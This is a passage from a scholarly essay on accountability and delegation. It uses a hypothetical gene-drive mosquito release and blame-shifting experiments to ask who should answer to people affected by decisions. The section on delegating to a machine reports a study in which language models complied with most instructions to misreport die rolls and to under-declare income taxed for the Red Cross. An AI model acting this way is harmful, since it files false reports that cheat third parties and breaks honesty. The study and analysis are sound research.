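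The difference between imposing and withholding therefore matters, but large enough numbers can outweigh it. Someone who thought an imposed death five times as bad as a death left unprevented would still release an insect that saved 8,000 people and was expected to kill 1,000. Contractualists can reach a similar result without adding lives together. A child in Avara who will die of malaria has a stronger complaint than a fisherman who will lose his living. This is true if we judge by outcomes, and also if we judge by prospects, provided the child's danger is great enough. Money can also largely repair the fisherman's loss. The argument from delay is strong here, but it is much weaker when waiting would deprive people of some convenience or income and going ahead might kill them. It is weaker still when a pause would produce information that nobody could use after an irreversible release.

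Nozick's discussion of drivers with epilepsy suggests what people who insist on a delay may owe. A person with epilepsy might drive for a lifetime without hurting anybody, and a driving ban is a serious disadvantage in a society that depends on cars. Nozick considers the claim that the people made safer by the ban should compensate those who can't drive, for instance by paying for taxis. By the same reasoning, if Corland wants two more years of tests, it should help to pay for bed nets and medicine in Avara in the meantime. Corland's judges and ministers would also hold power over people who never voted for them, so a mother in Avara would have the same grounds for asking them to justify the delay as a fisherman would have for asking the company to justify the release.

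## Accountability to those who grant power and to those affected by it

A director of the mosquito company could fairly say that the company is accountable, since shareholders can dismiss the directors, Avara's ministry can withdraw the permit, and a court can fine the company. Nobody can obtain everyone's consent to a technology that affects three countries, so it matters whether this accountability is enough. The premise about separation, however, is that decision-makers do not answer to the people exposed to the technology, and the fishermen are not among those the director says the company answers to.

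Accountability involves standards, judgement and sanctions. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, add that people must generally recognise that the standards are legitimate, that one party has the right to exercise the power in question and that the other has the right to call it to account.

Being able to stop or hurt the powerful is therefore not enough for accountability. If fishermen from Corland crossed the border and burned the cages, they would constrain the company without holding it to account. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, borrow an example from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some places gain and others get worse storms. One country, which has no democratic way to influence a decision made in Texas, sends soldiers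 to stop him.

Grant and Keohane also distinguish accountability from checks and balances, which prevent an action by requiring people with different institutional interests to cooperate. The American president's veto is a check, while Congress's power to impeach the president is a form of accountability because it works after a decision has been made, though not necessarily after any harm. Avara's permit is also a check, and a parliamentary inquiry into why the ministry granted it would be accountability. People who expect an inquiry may also behave better from the start.

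### The delegation and participation models

Grant and Keohane describe two models of who is entitled to hold the powerful to account. In the delegation model, it is the people who entrusted them with power, while in the participation model, it is the people affected by their actions.

The participation and delegation models rest on different views of what makes power legitimate. Supporters of participation hold that people know their own interests better than anyone else does and care about them more. They think people should ideally decide for themselves, and should each have an equal say when a decision has to be collective. Supporters of delegation hold that people have authority over others only if someone consented to give it to them for a purpose, not because of wealth, birth or superior force. On this view, people abuse their authority if they exceed their office or work against that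 purpose.

The participation and delegation models each have two versions, depending on whether the powerful follow instructions or use their own discretion. Participation with instructions is direct democracy. The villagers along Avara's river might meet, vote on the release and tell an official to carry out the result. Grant and Keohane call participation with discretion "populism". Avara might elect a president who promises to end malaria by whatever means seem best, and judge the results at the next election. Delegation with instructions is the relation of principal and agent. The technician opens the cages when and where the contractor says, and has failed if the contractor wanted something else. Under delegation with discretion, the powerful act as trustees, as judges do. A government appoints judges but cannot expect them to do what it wants, and a judge who rules against it may be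 doing the job well.

A democratic election satisfies all four versions, because voters both grant power and live with its effects. People therefore have little reason to notice the difference in domestic politics. Delegation also has an advantage, because people who hand over a decision can judge it from a distance and know whom to blame. If Avara's villagers had voted for the release, they would be judging their own decision.

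The World Bank, which lends money to developing countries, shows how far the models can differ. Governments created the Bank and fund it, and a weighted voting system gives the major financial powers control of its executive board. Senior officials who severely antagonise the United States government have to resign, and Grant and Keohane give the former chief economist Joseph Stiglitz as an example. Under the delegation model, this is how accountability should work. But a farmer who loses land to a dam that the Bank financed cannot make anyone resign. Keohane (2006), in *Accountability in World Politics*, calls accountability to those who grant power internal and accountability to those affected by it external, and argues that the real dispute is about "accountability to whom?" Bank officials think the non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that criticise them answer to nobody, while the NGOs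 think the same of the Bank, and both can be right. Environmentalists did put pressure on the Bank over its loans for dams in the 1980s, but they worked through political institutions in the states that supervised it.

The delegation model fits a company less well than it fits the Bank, which at least got its powers from governments. Grant and Keohane point out that multinational firms, like states and NGOs, were created without authorisation from anyone who represented the world's population. The mosquito company's shareholders entrusted the directors with their money, and the directors answer to them for it. But the shareholders never had authority over a river in Corland, so they could not delegate any, and by the delegation model's standard the directors' power over that river is not authority.

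### Seven ways to hold a company to account

Grant and Keohane list seven mechanisms of accountability in world politics. These mechanisms can also be applied to an ordinary technology company, such as one that delivers parcels by drone. Its investors supply capital and its customers order parcels. The people who live under its routes put up with noise and some chance that a drone will fall on them.

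| Mechanism | Who can demand information | Who judges | How they can punish | Does it reach people under the routes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Managers and the board | The same people | Lower pay, lost promotion, dismissal | Only if the company chooses to care about them |
| Supervisory | The aviation authority | The authority | Restrictions on flights, loss of a licence | Yes, if its duties include protecting them |
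| Fiscal | Lenders and public bodies that give grants | The same funders | Withholding the next payment | Rarely |
| Legal | Courts, often at the request of someone who sues | Judges | Orders, damages, criminal penalties | Yes, if the law gives them a claim |
| Market | Shareholders, bondholders and customers | Each of them separately | Selling shares, charging more interest, buying elsewhere | Only if investors or customers object on their behalf |
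| Peer | Other drone companies and industry bodies | The same organisations | Refusing to cooperate | Only if the peers share their concerns |
| Public reputational | Journalists and campaigners, who can ask but not compel | The public | Loss of prestige and goodwill | Only if their case attracts attention |

The company's investors are well protected, but they have little reason to protect anyone else. Grant and Keohane doubt that stockholders will object to conduct that benefits a firm at the expense of outsiders. If quieter drones would cost $20 million, shareholders have a financial interest in keeping the noisy ones. Customers can be demanding about what they buy. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, notes that makers of networking equipment must accept compatibility testing because nobody would buy a WiFi hotspot that works with only some devices. But a customer is much more likely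 to notice a faulty hotspot than a drone over someone else's garden.

Regulators and courts are more useful to third parties. Kun's other example is the car industry, which is legally required to let state-approved mechanics inspect its vehicles. An inspection that finds bad brakes protects pedestrians as well as drivers. In a well-governed country, then, the premise about separation is only partly true of the drone company, because the people under its routes can complain to the aviation authority, sue, and vote out the government that oversees the authority.

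The premise is much closer to the truth when the effects cross a border. Grant and Keohane find that at the global level, firms face only market and reputational pressure, which is stronger for consumer brands than for companies few people have heard of. In the late 1990s, activists criticised Nike for using contractors that ran sweatshops. Nike had not necessarily broken any law, but it had a brand to protect. The mosquito company sells to health ministries, so shoppers cannot boycott it, and few people outside Corland may ever hear about the fish.

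Reputation is also an unreliable sanction. In 1995 Greenpeace campaigned against Shell's plan to dispose of the Brent Spar oil installation in the North Sea, alleging that it contained 5,000 tons of oil. The campaign badly damaged Shell's reputation. Greenpeace later had to admit that it had greatly overestimated the amount, and an independent body broadly confirmed Shell's figure.

NGOs that speak for exposed people rarely answer to them. *The Principle of Affected Interests* (Fung 2013) describes a study in which Hans Peter Schmitz and colleagues asked the leaders of international NGOs to whom they ought to be accountable and to whom they actually were. The leaders thought they should answer to the people they helped, as well as to donors, boards and others, but in practice they answered mainly to donors and boards. Bad motives don't fully explain this gap, since the leaders already accepted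 much of the participation model. Donors can withdraw their money, while the people an NGO helps usually have no comparable leverage.

More accountability to one group can make matters worse for another. If Avara's voters can easily remove their health minister, the minister has more reason to please them and disregard Corland's fish. Grant and Keohane argue more generally that democracies can respond to their own citizens at the expense of foreigners.

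### Who counts as affected

The participation model needs a way to decide who has a claim. One modern answer is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray trace it to a maxim in Justinian's code of Roman law, that what touches all similarly must be approved by all. The political scientist Robert Dahl thought nobody was likely to find a better general principle of inclusion, but he also saw that it could support a friend's half-serious suggestion that Latin Americans should vote in United States elections.

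In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin defended the principle that everyone whose interests are affected by a decision should have a say in it. He preferred this to a rule that includes only the people whom a law binds. For example, a government's fishing quota binds only its own fishermen, but it affects foreign fishermen too.

Goodin also showed that the obvious version of the principle is circular, because nobody can know who is entitled to vote until the decision has been made. Suppose only Avara votes on the mosquito. It approves the release, the fish in Corland die, and the fishermen turn out to have been entitled to a vote. Now suppose the fishermen do vote, and there are enough of them to block the release. Nothing happens to their river, so they were not affected and had no claim to vote.

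*How to diagnose democratic deficits in global politics* (Koenig-Archibugi, 2016) describes how Goodin escaped the circle. Goodin first gave a vote to everyone whom any possible outcome would affect. But whoever sets the agenda determines which outcomes are possible, so he had to include everyone who would be affected by any option that might have been on the agenda. This means, in Goodin's words, "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". Including only those who would *probably* be affected reduces the number only slightly. Because this is hardly practicable, Goodin proposed instead that a limited world government could hear appeals from people harmed by states in which they have no vote, or that international law could oblige those states to compensate them.

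Fung thinks Goodin's circularity problem matters less than Goodin supposed, because nobody has to define the affected group permanently. He imagines two neighbouring towns that govern themselves without troubling each other. If one builds power plants that send toxins into the other, the second town's residents gain a claim to influence the first town's decisions. Fung would give people influence over any organisation whose decisions "regularly or deeply" affect their important interests, and would change who has influence as those effects change. This is sensible for a power plant, which can be cleaned up or closed after the neighbours gain influence. It is less useful for a single decision with permanent effects, because it may be too late to change the outcome by the time the people affected gain influence.

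Koenig-Archibugi's solution is to look at the order of decisions. An early decision can narrow the options in later ones, so that fewer people need a say in them. Suppose Avara, Bessin and Corland agreed that no country may release an insect able to spread beyond its borders. Avara could then choose among the remaining methods by itself. Koenig-Archibugi applies the idea to child labour, following decisions from the global definition of the problem down to a project in villages in Uttar Pradesh, India. The approach works well as long as the affected people had a real say in the early decision. The mosquito company made the first important decision, to develop an insect that would spread, without asking any of the three countries.

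A more basic doubt is whether being affected gives anyone a claim at all. Nozick imagined four men proposing to one woman. Her choice matters greatly to all four, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries. Fung excludes the case by applying the principle only to organisations, but that does not explain why she may decide alone. A better explanation is that the suitors had no claim on her, whereas the fishermen have at least some claim that others not destroy their living. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* makes the related objection that arguments for global democracy based on the principle do not specify well enough what is wrong with being affected.

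People who stand to lose should not be the only ones with a say, though. *The All-Affected Principle and the Question of Asymmetry* rejects that restriction as a general rule and looks instead to the reasons for including people at all. In the mosquito case, the restriction could leave the fishermen alone to decide whether children in Avara go on catching malaria.

### Unequal stakes and equal votes

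Even if everyone could agree on who is affected, some people would be affected far more than others. Suppose three people vote on three proposals, each of which would give a different person a gain of 10 and the other two a loss of 2 each. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one. If votes are weighted by how much each voter stands to gain or lose, all three pass by 10 to 4, and everyone ends up 6 better off.

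In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) use a case like this, without the invented numbers, to argue that votes should be weighted by how much the decision affects each voter. They agree with Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey that "one person, one vote" is attractive mainly when stakes are roughly equal. Goodin and Ana Tanasoca instead propose giving everyone the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. They fear that weighted votes would favour people with more property. Angell and Huseby reply that having a large sum of money at stake does not necessarily give someone a strong interest, and that a billionaire's investment may matter less than a site that a few poor people depend on for their way of life.

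This is a good reply in principle, but somebody has to measure the stakes, and the decision-maker often has most of the relevant information. Weighted voting also might not help the fishermen, because Avara and Bessin have so much at stake that they would probably outvote Corland with or without it. The fishermen would have taken part in the decision but would still be exposed to the risk, perhaps without anyone having explained why they should bear it.

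A right to an answer may be worth more than a vote to people affected by a decision, and it does not require a world electorate. Fung and Gray include several weaker kinds of influence under the all-affected principle, such as standing to speak at a public council, or rules that oblige decision-makers to review the effects on other people. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* takes a similar approach and examines how people outside an artificial intelligence company could contest its decisions.

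### Affected or coerced?

A rival view is that people are entitled to a say only in decisions that coerce them. Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, argues that coercion always invades a person's independence because it subjects them to another's will, even when they still have plenty of good options. A state must therefore justify its coercion to everyone it coerces, and on a democratic view those people must be able to take part in the decision. Abizadeh sets aside the all-affected principle without rejecting it, because the argument does not need it. Someone who thought that *only* coercion mattered could argue that the mosquito company need not give the fishermen a say, since it neither threatens them nor forces them to do anything.

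States can imprison people who disobey them, which is a good reason to hold them to stricter standards than shops. But a fisherman loses his catch whether the state bans fishing or someone else empties the river of fish. Koenig-Archibugi, citing Laura Valentini, observes that interference without coercion can also reduce people's ability to lead their lives as they think best.

The test of coercion also implies a large electorate. Abizadeh concludes that states must justify their border controls to foreigners, because border guards coerce them too. Goodin adds, in a chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), that states claim the right to prosecute foreigners abroad for counterfeiting their currency or planning terrorism. If everyone subject to a law should help make it, many foreigners should have a vote on such laws.

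A more promising position is that private power needs justification, though not necessarily through elections. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) defends this position for organisations that use automated systems to make decisions about people's jobs, education or health care. The right way to justify power depends on the kind of power and on how burdensome the process would be. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, denies that legitimacy is a reason to involve more people in more decisions about AI. One can accept this and still think that an AI company owes an explanation to the people it affects. The argument about power needs only this weaker claim, because it concludes that decision-makers should answer to the people their decisions affect, not that everyone should vote on every decision.

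### When the harm cannot be undone

Asking decision-makers to answer for a decision after they have made it also avoids most of Goodin's circle. Once the fish have died, it is too late to prevent the loss, but it is fairly clear which fishermen have lost their living, even if the cause is still in dispute.

A forum that judges a decision afterwards can help by getting the decision reversed, leading the decision-maker to act differently next time, or deterring bad decisions because people expect its judgement. If a power plant does 10 units of damage a year and a forum has it closed after two years, the total damage is 20 units. If the forum cannot stop the damage, the total reaches 500 units after fifty years. Courts can award damages, but money cannot reverse some harms, such as the extinction of a species.

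Learning from mistakes does not help much either. Kun says the purpose of accountability is to steer future behaviour, with punishment only as a means, and lists updating the AI system as the last step. This suits products that their makers can revise. The mosquito company may learn a lot from killing the fish in Corland, and the next country may benefit, but an improved insect would not help Corland.

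Deterrence remains, but it is weaker than it looks. If the fish die out fifteen years after the release and directors usually serve for six, most of those who voted will have retired. A forum can dismiss a director only once, so the penalty is the same whether the fishermen lose one season's catch or the whole river. Directors who believe the insect is harmless do not expect to be punished, so the threat does little to prevent honest mistakes. Harsher sanctions may also deter beneficial projects. Grant and Keohane suggest that the World Bank, after criticism of its big dams, is likely to be very reluctant to build more, even ones that would do more good than harm.

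So people exposed to irreversible decisions need checks as well as accountability. Someone who answers to them must be able to question the company and make it wait before the contractor opens the cages. This brings back part of Goodin's problem, because at that stage nobody knows who will be affected, only who might be. People in the families of Avara could also die during the wait. A trial on a remote island would ease both difficulties, since a forum could judge real results before the final decision. But if an edited insect passes its change to nearly all its offspring, a few escapes might be enough to spread it, so starting the trial would itself be the irreversible decision.

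## Delegation and the shifting of blame

The mosquito company hired a contractor to release its insects, as many businesses would. A contractor may know the river better, have staff nearby, or do the work for less. Delegation can also make a promise more believable. A government that hands control of interest rates to an independent central bank finds it harder to break its promise to keep inflation low. People who are given real authority over a project may also work harder at it.

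Another attraction of delegation is that the agent may take the blame. Machiavelli advised princes to leave unpopular measures to others and to grant favours themselves. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, quote a consultancy that advertised temporary executives to companies in trouble. These executives would make the unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the permanent managers could take over "untainted by any residual negative feelings". They also cite the economist Roland Vaubel, who argued that the International Monetary Fund shields lending governments from resentment by imposing harsh conditions on borrowing countries itself.

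In the delegation model of accountability, the principal holds the agent to account. If outsiders also blame the agent, the principal may escape accountability even when the people affected know what happened and can punish someone for it.

### Punishing the agent

To test whether delegating a decision shifts the blame for it, Bartling and Fischbacher put students in Zurich into anonymous groups of four and had each group divide 20 points, worth about $2.40 each. One student, A, could choose a fair split of 5 points each or an unfair split that gave 9 points each to A and a second student, B, and 1 point each to the other two, the receivers. In the main version, A could also hand the choice to B, who then had to choose. One of the receivers, drawn at random, could then spend a point to take up to seven points in total from the other players. Both receivers stated in advance what they would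 do in every possible case, depending on which split was chosen and who chose it.

When A chose the unfair split, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from A. When A delegated and B chose the unfair split, they took only 1.31 points from A and 3.96 from B. They punished hardly anyone after a fair split. Unlike the fishermen of Corland, the receivers had full information and the power to impose a sanction, yet they still punished A much less when A delegated the choice.

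Punishment made it unprofitable for A to choose unfairly in person. An A who did so ended up with 9 − 4.27 = 4.73 points on average, slightly less than the 4.80 from choosing fairly. Delegating earned A an average of 5.93 points, because 8 of the 20 Bs who received the choice chose unfairly and receivers mostly blamed them for it. When receivers could punish, 56% of As delegated, compared with only 17% in a version without punishment. Without punishment, an A who wanted 9 points could take them directly, so the increase is good evidence that people delegate to avoid punishment, although each percentage comes from only about 35 students.

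In this experiment, the option to delegate changed who took the blame but had almost no effect on how often the receivers got an unfair split. With punishment in place, that split occurred in 38% of groups when A could not delegate and in 39% when A could.

Three variations tested how far the shifting goes.

| Version | Points A lost for choosing unfairly | Points A lost when delegation led to the unfair split | Points B lost in that case | Share of As who delegated |
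|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 4.27 | 1.31 | 3.96 | 56% |
| A can delegate only to a die | 4.64 | 2.98 | 0.68 | 39% |
| A can only choose fairly or delegate | Not possible | 1.53 | 2.85 | 78% |
| Ten rounds with changing groups | 3.43 | 0.86 | 3.09 | 59% |

Everyone knew that the die would produce the unfair split with a probability of 0.4. The die relieved A of some blame, but much less than a human agent did. In the version where A could not choose the unfair split directly, delegating was the only way for A to get 9 points, so the receivers had more reason to suspect A's motives. They still took almost twice as much from B as from A. Receivers' punishment of As who delegated showed no trend over the ten rounds, while the share of As who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

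### Measuring each player's share

Bartling and Fischbacher explain these punishments with a measure of responsibility. The measure starts with the probability of the unfair split before anyone has acted. Each choice may raise that probability, and a player's responsibility is their share of the total rise. Rises due to chance, such as a die roll, do not count because only players can be responsible. If the unfair split does not occur, every player's responsibility is zero.

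The results of the main version can illustrate the calculation. Of the 36 As, 6 chose the unfair split and 20 delegated, and 8 of those 20 Bs then chose it. The starting probability is therefore

6/36 + (20/36 × 8/20) = 14/36 ≈ 0.389.

By delegating, A raises the probability of the unfair split by 0.011, to 8/20, or 0.4. B then raises it by 0.6, to 1, by choosing that split. A's share of the total increase is 0.011/0.611, or about 2%, and B's is the other 98%.

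Receivers actually took about a quarter of the points they deducted from A (1.31 out of 5.27) and the rest from B. Bartling and Fischbacher base their calculation on what punishers would have believed about how As and Bs behaved, rather than on the observed frequencies. They estimated those beliefs by asking 32 other students to guess, and A's average share is again 2%. Part of the gap may have nothing to do with delegation. Receivers took 0.75 points from B even when A had made the unfair choice and B had done nothing, so they may have resented anyone who ended up with 9 points.

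Despite this gap, the measure predicted punishment better than the alternatives. On its own it accounted for 42% of the variation, compared with 21% for the inequality of the outcome, 29% for the unkindness of each player's action, and 37% for those two combined.

This measure would be a poor guide to who deserves blame, however. Suppose every company always hires a contractor and every contractor always cuts corners. The harm is then certain before anyone acts, so nobody raises its probability. By this measure nobody is responsible, and the same would be true of any bad practice that became universal. A man who fires a revolver at a sleeping person and happens to hit an empty chamber would also be blameless. Bartling and Fischbacher do not offer the measure as a complete account of responsibility, so these objections apply only to someone who would use it as one.

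### Agents who have no fair option

In the main version, B could have chosen fairly and did not, so the receivers had a reason to blame B. An agent who could not have prevented the unfair outcome has a much better excuse. *Shifting the blame to a powerless intermediary* (Oexl and Grossman, 2013) tested whether such an agent still draws blame away from the principal.

In an experiment that Oexl describes in a doctoral thesis, a principal could split $20 equally with an agent and two receivers, or keep $9, give the agent $9, and leave one receiver with $2 and the other with nothing. If the principal delegated, the agent could decide only which receiver got the $2. Everyone could see that delegating ruled out the fair split. Receivers nevertheless punished principals less for delegating than for choosing an unfair split themselves, and they punished the agent more. In another version, the agent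 only pressed a button that made the computer pick one of the two receivers. Receivers again punished the principal less for delegating, but they did not punish the agent significantly more.

This result is hard to reconcile with the measure based on probabilities. The unfair outcome became certain when the principal delegated, so by that measure the principal should have had all the responsibility and the agent none. One possible explanation is that the agent still chose which receiver would get nothing, and that receiver had a personal reason to resent the choice. This would fit with the finding that agents who only pressed a button received no extra blame. But it does not explain why receivers became more lenient towards the principal.

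In an earlier experiment by the economist Lucas Coffman, which Bartling and Fischbacher summarise, the punisher could take money only from the principal. Principals could keep $10 directly or take it from an intermediary who would otherwise have shared it with a recipient. Those who took all $10 from the intermediary still received less punishment than those who kept it directly. Principals can therefore escape some blame even when punishers have no agent to punish instead.

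Oexl gives the example of the drug company Merck, which sold the rights to a cancer drug to a smaller firm, Ovation. Ovation then raised the price more than tenfold, and the public generally did not hold Merck responsible. Yet if the seller demands a high enough price for the rights, the buyer may have to charge patients more to avoid a loss. The mosquito company could similarly let its contractor choose the riverbank and the day of the release, but not whether to release the insects.

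Subtracting points from another player may not be the same as blaming them. Hill (2015), in *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, also objects that researchers had not shown that players regarded unequal splits as wrong. Hill gave people short stories in which a legislature delegated policy to a government agency, and asked how much each was to blame. Participants blamed the legislature significantly less when it acted through an agency than when it produced the result directly, even if the agency had no power to change anything. This makes it less likely that the earlier results were merely a product of the games.

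### Choosing a convenient agent

Outside the laboratory, a principal can usually look for an agent who will do what the principal wants without being told. *Self-interest through agency* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2007) studied this over 12 rounds. In each round, a principal had $10 to share with a recipient who had no say. Some principals decided the amount themselves. Others had to act through one of three agents, and after seeing what the agent gave, they could keep that agent or switch. Agents earned 20 cents for every principal who chose them and lost 10 cents for every principal who did not, however they divided the money.

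Nobody told the agents to be selfish, but principals kept an agent who had given the recipient nothing 93% of the time, and one who had given $5 only 39% of the time. At first, recipients received about as much through agents as from principals who decided directly. In rounds five to eight, they received an average of $1.11 through agents and $2.32 from principals who decided directly. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (2010), the published version of this research, covers three experiments and reports that recipients got significantly less through agents, and often close to nothing.

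Experiments on delegation bear on the claim that a lack of accountability leads to more harmful decisions. Bartling and Fischbacher assigned agents at random and found no increase in unfair outcomes. When principals could choose their agents, recipients received less, but the effect depended on whether agents willing to give little were available. In two of the seven sessions that used agents throughout, the agents were unusually generous and unpredictable, and principals kept switching without finding one who would reliably give nothing.

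After the experiment, participants rated how responsible they felt for what the recipients got, on a scale from −2 to +2. Principals who had decided directly averaged 0.73, principals who had used agents −0.13, and agents 0.69. Hamman and colleagues had predicted that neither the agents nor the principals who used them would feel responsible, but the agents felt almost as responsible as principals who had decided directly. Recipients could not punish anybody in this experiment, so fear of punishment cannot explain why principals preferred selfish agents. A more likely reason is that principals wanted the money without having to think of themselves as selfish.

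In the last four rounds, some principals could choose whether to keep using agents. About 60% took the decision back, yet in most of those rounds they gave recipients only 10 or 20 cents, compared with about $2 from principals who had never used an agent. They may never have wanted to share. Eight rounds with selfish agents may instead have changed their idea of what was normal, which would be more worrying, but the data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

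### When delegation does not protect the principal

In *Receiving Credit*, Argenton, Potters and Yang (2022) repeated the Zurich game online with American students. The pattern of blame was the same but weaker. Receivers took 1.96 points from an A who chose unfairly and 1.00 from an A whose agent did. But only 12% of As delegated, compared with 10% in a version without punishment, so there was little sign that people delegated to avoid blame.

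Mild punishment may be the reason. In this version, an A who chose unfairly could expect to keep 9 − 1.96 = 7.04 points. Only 24% of Bs chose the unfair split, so an A who delegated could expect about 5.6. An A who wanted the most points therefore did best by making the unfair choice personally, whereas in Zurich delegating paid more points. If this is right, heavier sanctions that fall only on whoever makes the final choice could give principals a stronger reason to delegate it.

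Argenton and colleagues found that delegation shifts credit as well as blame. When receivers could add points instead of removing them, they gave A 3.24 points for choosing the fair split and 2.13 when B chose it on A's behalf. A decision-maker who expects praise therefore has a reason not to delegate. The mosquito company, for example, might announce the fall in malaria itself and leave the contractor to answer questions about the fish.

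Sending someone else to deliver bad news is a weaker form of delegation, and it can backfire. In an experiment reported in *Shifting Blame?* (Garofalo and Rott, 2018), the decision-maker always chose the split, but either the decision-maker or a spokesperson announced it to the receivers. When receivers could punish the two by different amounts, 45% punished an unfair split if the decision-maker announced it, and 66% did if the spokesperson announced it.

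The difference in punishment came from the message rather than from who delivered it. Whoever announced an unfair split had to choose between two prewritten messages, one expressing regret and the other saying that the sender needed the money and that the receiver would have done the same. Spokespersons usually chose the regretful message, which receivers punished more, apparently because they saw it as an attempt to shift the blame. Among receivers who got that message, 75% punished when it came from the decision-maker and 69% when it came from the spokesperson. This difference is not significant, though only eight receivers got the regretful message from a decision-maker.

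Garofalo and Rott's results are compatible with the Zurich experiment, because their spokespersons had no power over the split. Receivers took an average of €1.58 from the decision-maker, but still took €1.14 from the spokesperson. People seem to excuse a principal who gives up the final choice, or appears to, but not one who keeps the choice and sends somebody else to apologise for it.

### Delegating to a machine

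A principal can also delegate to a machine, often without having to say exactly what it should do. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, examined this with a test of honesty. People rolled a die ten times in private and earned one cent for each spot they reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they had rolled.

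When people reported die rolls themselves, 95% were honest. Others had to have a machine report for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it.

| How people reported or instructed the machine | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule saying what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of examples for the machine to learn from | About 50% |
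| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People who wrote rules had to spell out the lie, for instance by telling the machine to report a six after rolling a two. People who used the dial only had to say that they cared about profit. Köbis and colleagues think the vaguer methods make cheating morally easier because people don't have to state, even to themselves, what they are asking for. But honesty also fell by about 20 points among people who wrote explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected and which vagueness cannot explain.

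People did not seem to choose the machine as a cover for cheating. In a second study, participants could decide whether to delegate, and about half did so whichever method was offered, although the researchers had predicted that more would delegate when the method was vaguer. Honesty levels among those who delegated were similar to those in the first study.

Further studies compared human agents with language models, which take instructions in ordinary words. In the die task, people asked humans to cheat about as often as they asked machines to. In a task where they could under-report income subject to a tax for the Red Cross, they wanted machines to declare slightly less of it (82.9%) than humans (85.0%). But human agents carried out only roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money, while the models carried out about 95% in the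 die task and about 60% in the tax task. An explicit ban on false reports, added to the end of the user's instructions, reduced the models' compliance more than a general reminder about honesty did.

The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are all old now, so these rates may be a poor guide to current systems. The results for rules, examples and the dial will stay relevant longer because they record what people asked for and do not depend on any language model.

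Human agents' reluctance is a safeguard that principals cannot always remove. The principals in Hamman and colleagues' study had to search for a selfish agent and sometimes failed to find one. A principal with a machine that does whatever it is told need not search. The die-roll studies concern what people are willing to ask for, and nobody in them could punish the principal, so they do not show whether victims would blame a principal less for acting through a machine. The receivers in Zurich blamed A more for delegating to a die than for delegating to a person, so victims might well blame a principal more for using a machine.

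### Does responsibility move, or only blame?

These experiments measure how people assign blame, which may differ from how they ought to assign it. Delegation can reduce a principal's actual moral responsibility. Suppose the mosquito company gives an independent biologist full power to cancel the release, and the biologist takes a bribe from a supplier and approves it. The directors chose someone who knew more about fish than they did, and they had no reason to expect corruption. They are less to blame than if they had ignored a warning about the fish. If they had picked a contractor because it never asked questions, they could have foreseen the result and would have little excuse.

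In the Zurich game, 60% of Bs chose the fair split, so an A who delegated exposed the receivers to a 40% chance of the unfair split, while an A who chose it directly made it certain. If punishment matched the risk A imposed, every A who delegated would lose 40% of the 4.27 points lost for choosing the unfair split directly, or about 1.71 points, whatever B did. As who delegated actually lost 1.31 points when B was unfair and 0.24 when B was fair, an average of 0.67. By this standard, receivers were right to punish delegation less than a direct choice, but they reduced the punishment far too much.

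Someone who thinks blame should depend on outcomes will reject this standard, and may argue that B's free choice relieves A of blame. That argument has some force in the Zurich game, but it cannot explain the leniency that Oexl and Grossman found, because their agents were not free to choose fairly.

An agent can also take on blame without reducing the principal's. A person who hires a killer and the killer can both be fully to blame for the murder. The measure based on probabilities rules this out, because the players' shares can never add up to more than one. The game also pushed receivers towards dividing the blame, since they could deduct at most seven points in total and anyone who deducted all seven from B had none left for A. This limit cannot be the whole explanation, because Coffman's punishers could take money only from the principal and Hill's participants rated blame, yet both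 groups were more lenient towards principals who acted through someone else.

The directors who trusted the corrupt biologist could still have to answer for whom they appointed, what they asked for and whether they checked the work.

### Boards and governments

The players in these games were mostly students, playing anonymously for small sums. In Zurich, the unfair split cost each receiver 4 points, or just under $10. A company's directors have far more at stake, know their contractors and may have to deal with the same regulator for years. The exact percentages are therefore unlikely to apply to them.

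Some of the differences probably make blame easier to shift outside the laboratory. Receivers in the games always knew that A had delegated and what A could have done instead. A fisherman may see only the technician at the river and never learn that nine directors voted. Directors can also choose a contractor for its record and can hint at what they want without putting it in writing.

Other differences between the games and real cases make it harder for the principal to escape blame. Journalists and official inquiries can spend years tracing a decision back to a boardroom, and contractors facing punishment have a strong reason to produce the emails they received. A court may also make an employer pay even if the public is angry only with the employee. The receivers in the games acted on immediate judgement, with no legal rules to guide them.

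Hill's study is closer to real government than the games are, but rating blame in a short story is still quite different from voting against a legislator. The experiments together are good evidence that people tend to blame principals less when someone else makes or carries out the final choice, but weaker evidence that decision-makers delegate for this reason. The Zurich students did, but the American students hardly used the opportunity, and Oexl found that principals who expected delegation to protect them were not significantly more likely to delegate. Boards and ministries also have ordinary reasons to delegate, which the games deliberately removed, so using a contractor is not by itself a sign that a company was avoiding blame.

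Hamman and colleagues suggest requiring principals to review their agents' decisions and either approve or overrule them. American law already does something similar for company accounts. After the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose senior managers had allegedly left the details of the fraud to others, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act required chief executives to personally certify their companies' accounts. A chief executive who has signed them can still claim to have trusted the accountants, but can no longer claim that the accounts were someone else's responsibility.

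## Responsibility spread over many people and organisations

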